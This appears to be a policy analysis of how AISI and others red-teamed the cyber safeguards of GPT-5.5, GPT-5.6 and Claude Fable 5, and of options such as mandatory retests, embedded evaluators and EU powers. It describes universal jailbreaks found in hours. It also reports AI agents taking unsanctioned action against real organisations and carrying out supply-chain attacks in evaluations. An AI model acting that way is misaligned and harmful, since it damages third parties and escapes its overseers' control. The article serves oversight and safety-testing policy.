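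The GPT-5.6 card shows that OpenAI can publish more of this kind of information. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cases in a difficult cyber test set. It also said that four private organisations had tested the safeguards for more than a month, with access from 3 June 2026, and that they could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI said that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each specific jailbreak AISI had reported.

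With a similar sentence about GPT-5.5, readers would at least have known whether OpenAI had tried AISI's attack against the updated safeguards. OpenAI could still have added one when it revised the online card on 24 April.

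## What the case shows about government testing

AISI tests models with the developer's consent, so OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before AISI had checked the repaired safeguards. Critics of this arrangement draw several lessons from the case, and the documents support some of them much better than others.

### What the record supports

AISI relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, but the published documents contain no sign that OpenAI refused anything AISI asked for on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a better example of the problem with voluntary access. AISI had access to that model, but Transformer reported that CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, did not. CISA had an obvious use for the model but apparently no way to insist on getting it.

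The case also shows directly that AISI depends on the version it receives, because a configuration issue in OpenAI's version stopped the final check. OpenAI doesn't say who caused the issue, but the fact that it supplied the version suggests the mistake was its own. Before launch, AISI presumably couldn't get the right version elsewhere, because the model and its monitors run on OpenAI's systems. After launch, it could have tested the public product as an ordinary customer, but without the help OpenAI gives official testers.

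OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without a retest, so it evidently didn't have to wait for one. This doesn't show that OpenAI overruled AISI, because neither organisation has said whether AISI asked for more time, and AISI may have been content to continue testing after the launch.

The public first heard about the safeguard test from OpenAI. AISI published its own evaluation of GPT-5.5 a week later, and AISI's summary of that post covers only the model's capabilities. AISI's publication terms are not public, so it is unknown whether OpenAI could have kept the jailbreak secret. AISI does publish results that are unfavorable to developers. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

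### The critics' case

In his article for Transformer, Hashim called it "laudable" that companies let AISI and others test models before release. But he complained that the testers could not confirm that a model was safe to release, and that the company did not have to listen to them. He thought this might have been acceptable in 2023, but not in 2026, when models posed real risks to national security. He also said the problem went beyond OpenAI, because nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

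The argument is strongest when one compares the two companies' releases. More depended on OpenAI's safeguards than on Anthropic's, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to everyone, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability, to a small group. AISI had broken OpenAI's safeguards and could not recheck them. After such a failure, one would expect a developer to have to show an outsider that its repair worked, but OpenAI judged its own repair while it stood to gain from launching on time. The people most exposed to a mistake, such as the owners of poorly defended networks, had no say in the decision.

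Hashim went a little too far when he wrote that "we have no idea" whether the safeguards were good enough, because the other red-teamers' results are some evidence. He also argued that no developer should make the final decision on release, but he didn't say who should make it or what standard they should apply.

One reply to the critics is that OpenAI can keep fixing GPT-5.5 after release because the model runs on its own systems. If someone finds a new jailbreak, OpenAI can block it for every user, which it couldn't do if it had published the model for download. This makes a premature launch less serious, but a later fix doesn't help anyone whose network an attacker has already broken into.

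### The case for testing by consent

AISI found a serious flaw, a universal jailbreak, before the public had the model. OpenAI made changes and disclosed the finding on the day of release. OpenAI does not report that any other tester found the same jailbreak, so without AISI it might well have launched GPT-5.5 with that attack still working. This is an inference, since another team could have found it without OpenAI mentioning it. Even an imperfect repair is probably better than leaving a known universal jailbreak open.

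Consent may also get testers better information. If AISI could block a launch, any weakness it found could delay OpenAI's release, so OpenAI would have a reason to show it as little as the law allowed. For now, OpenAI has let AISI see its monitors' reasoning, which an outside attacker can't see and a regulator might struggle to get. But AISI's findings protect the public only as far as OpenAI acts on them.

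Developers also have a legitimate reason to be careful about who gets their most capable models. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident, and has since tightened the security of its testing environment. A law that gave more bodies access to versions with fewer refusals would create more places where such an accident could happen.

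### More access, and more jailbreaks, for GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave AISI a much better chance to test the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each jailbreak attempt. The two organisations worked in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI improving the system in response.

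AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and they often took only hours to develop. Some worked on long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks, so an attacker could have reduced refusals without weakening the model.

AISI attacked GPT-5.6 again after each set of improvements and got through every time. GPT-5.5 had no such retests, but AISI would likely have broken its final configuration too if it had received a working version. This is only an inference from a later model, and AISI's inside knowledge of GPT-5.6 probably made its attacks easier to develop than an outsider's would be.

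OpenAI does not report an independent retest of its last fixes for GPT-5.6. It says it mitigated everything the four private red-teaming organisations found before launch, but says only that it had worked on the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI committed to do more testing of the model with AISI.

OpenAI also measured how its fixes affected one known attack. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made additional changes. AISI's results are a better guide to how the safeguards would handle a different attack.

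AISI's finding on GPT-5.5 may not be the reason it got deeper access afterwards. AISI had similarly deep access to the biological safeguards in 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI also had to consider the US government. Still, OpenAI did not respond to an embarrassing result by shutting AISI out, which is a point in favour of the voluntary arrangement.

### What happened when a government intervened

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bove (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, because Anthropic meant it for general use. To comply with the order, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

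The government's evidence, as far as Anthropic has described it, was weaker than AISI's evidence on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its bugs. Anthropic replied that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

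Anthropic also said that AISI, the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That total can't be compared directly with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the hours were AISI's. If the claim is right, though, it supports OpenAI's critics, because it means that a company could make a universal jailbreak much harder to find only weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. But many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much.

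Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised another concern besides jailbreaking. He wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The two explanations are compatible, since such users could jailbreak a public model to get what they want from it. An official told Congress in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

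The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions commits Anthropic to letting an outside body confirm the repair. The government may have tested the new safeguards itself during the negotiations, but Sobhan doesn't list such a test among the conditions.

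| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak before release | Yes | Yes, in every round | None found, according to Anthropic |
| Reported government intervention | None | US request to limit the rollout | US export controls for 18 days |
| Independent check of the last repairs | Attempted, not completed | None reported | Unclear |

Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because two governments were involved and Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5.5. Still, GPT-5.5 went on sale with a proven universal jailbreak and no reported intervention, while a government shut down Fable 5, which had a narrower flaw. Governments that can stop a release also need a standard for when to do so if their decisions are to be consistent.

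The GPT-5.6 column shows an intermediate case. OpenAI at first limited that model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch because the US government asked it to. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A developer can evidently hold back a model for a few weeks when a government wants it to, but such requests don't always work. Bove, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

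### A retest before release

A compulsory retest is the proposed remedy that most closely fits the GPT-5.5 case. It would have required OpenAI to send AISI a working copy of the launch configuration and wait for the result. Retrying the old attack would probably have taken less than a day. Searching for a new one would take longer, but not long enough to threaten a product.

To see how long a search AISI would need, suppose that an expert team took six hours on average to break the original safeguards, and that each hour of searching had the same chance of success. The team would then have only about a 5% chance of finding nothing in 18 hours, so an unsuccessful search of that length would be fairly good evidence that the updates had helped. AISI had timed only one successful search, which is a poor basis for an average, so it would want to search for longer. Even 60 hours of searching would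 take two people less than a week.

Deciding what should happen if the retest fails is harder. If the rule had been that no universal jailbreak may remain, OpenAI could not have released GPT-5.6 after any of the rounds it describes. A workable rule would have to define how much expert effort is enough and how much harm a jailbreak must allow before it counts. Anthropic proposed part of this after the Fable 5 dispute, when it said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

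The release schedule also has to leave time for a retest. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework under which developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. A month would have been ample time to retest GPT-5.5. But the framework is voluntary and does not cover access for AISI.

### Evaluators inside the company

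In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, made a good argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model itself, so an evaluator who receives only a nearly finished model can't assess those risks.

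Someone with access to OpenAI's deployment settings could have compared the version AISI tested with the one about to launch, and perhaps fixed the configuration issue the same day. They could also have repeated AISI's attack on the launch configuration.

The first agreements are narrower than that. OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. That is a different problem from a user jailbreaking a model for help with a cyber attack, and evaluators studying it might never have looked at the problem AISI found. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

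Evaluators working inside the company may not get to check its fixes either. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two organisations that tried the arrangement at OpenAI in the summer had not verified its fixes when they published their findings, and that OpenAI could redact what they published. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. With that right, AISI could have told the public what went wrong with its version of GPT-5.5 and whether it had asked for another. AISI may already have such a right, but no published document confirms it.

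The evaluators' independence is another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. AISI is more independent because it is a public body with its own budget. Embedded evaluation is voluntary, as AISI's testing is, so the developer controls access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

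### Legal powers

The European Union has gone furthest towards testing that doesn't need the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model, either to evaluate it directly or to have independent experts do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

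These powers took effect more than three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If they had been in effect in April, the Commission could have demanded access to the configuration the public was using and had experts attack it, whether or not OpenAI wanted another test. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a model, so OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with the repair unchecked. The Commission would also have needed testers as skilled as AISI's.

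Britain has no comparable law. A fairly narrow power would have been enough in this case. If AISI found a universal jailbreak in a model with dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to supply the launch configuration and wait a fixed number of days while AISI tested it again. Parliament would not have to decide in advance how safe a model must be. OpenAI would still have made the final decision, but it would have seen AISI's second result first. For now, AISI still relies on cooperation. In October 2026, it published its views on technical best practice for AI developers and explained how it would work with industry to develop that practice.
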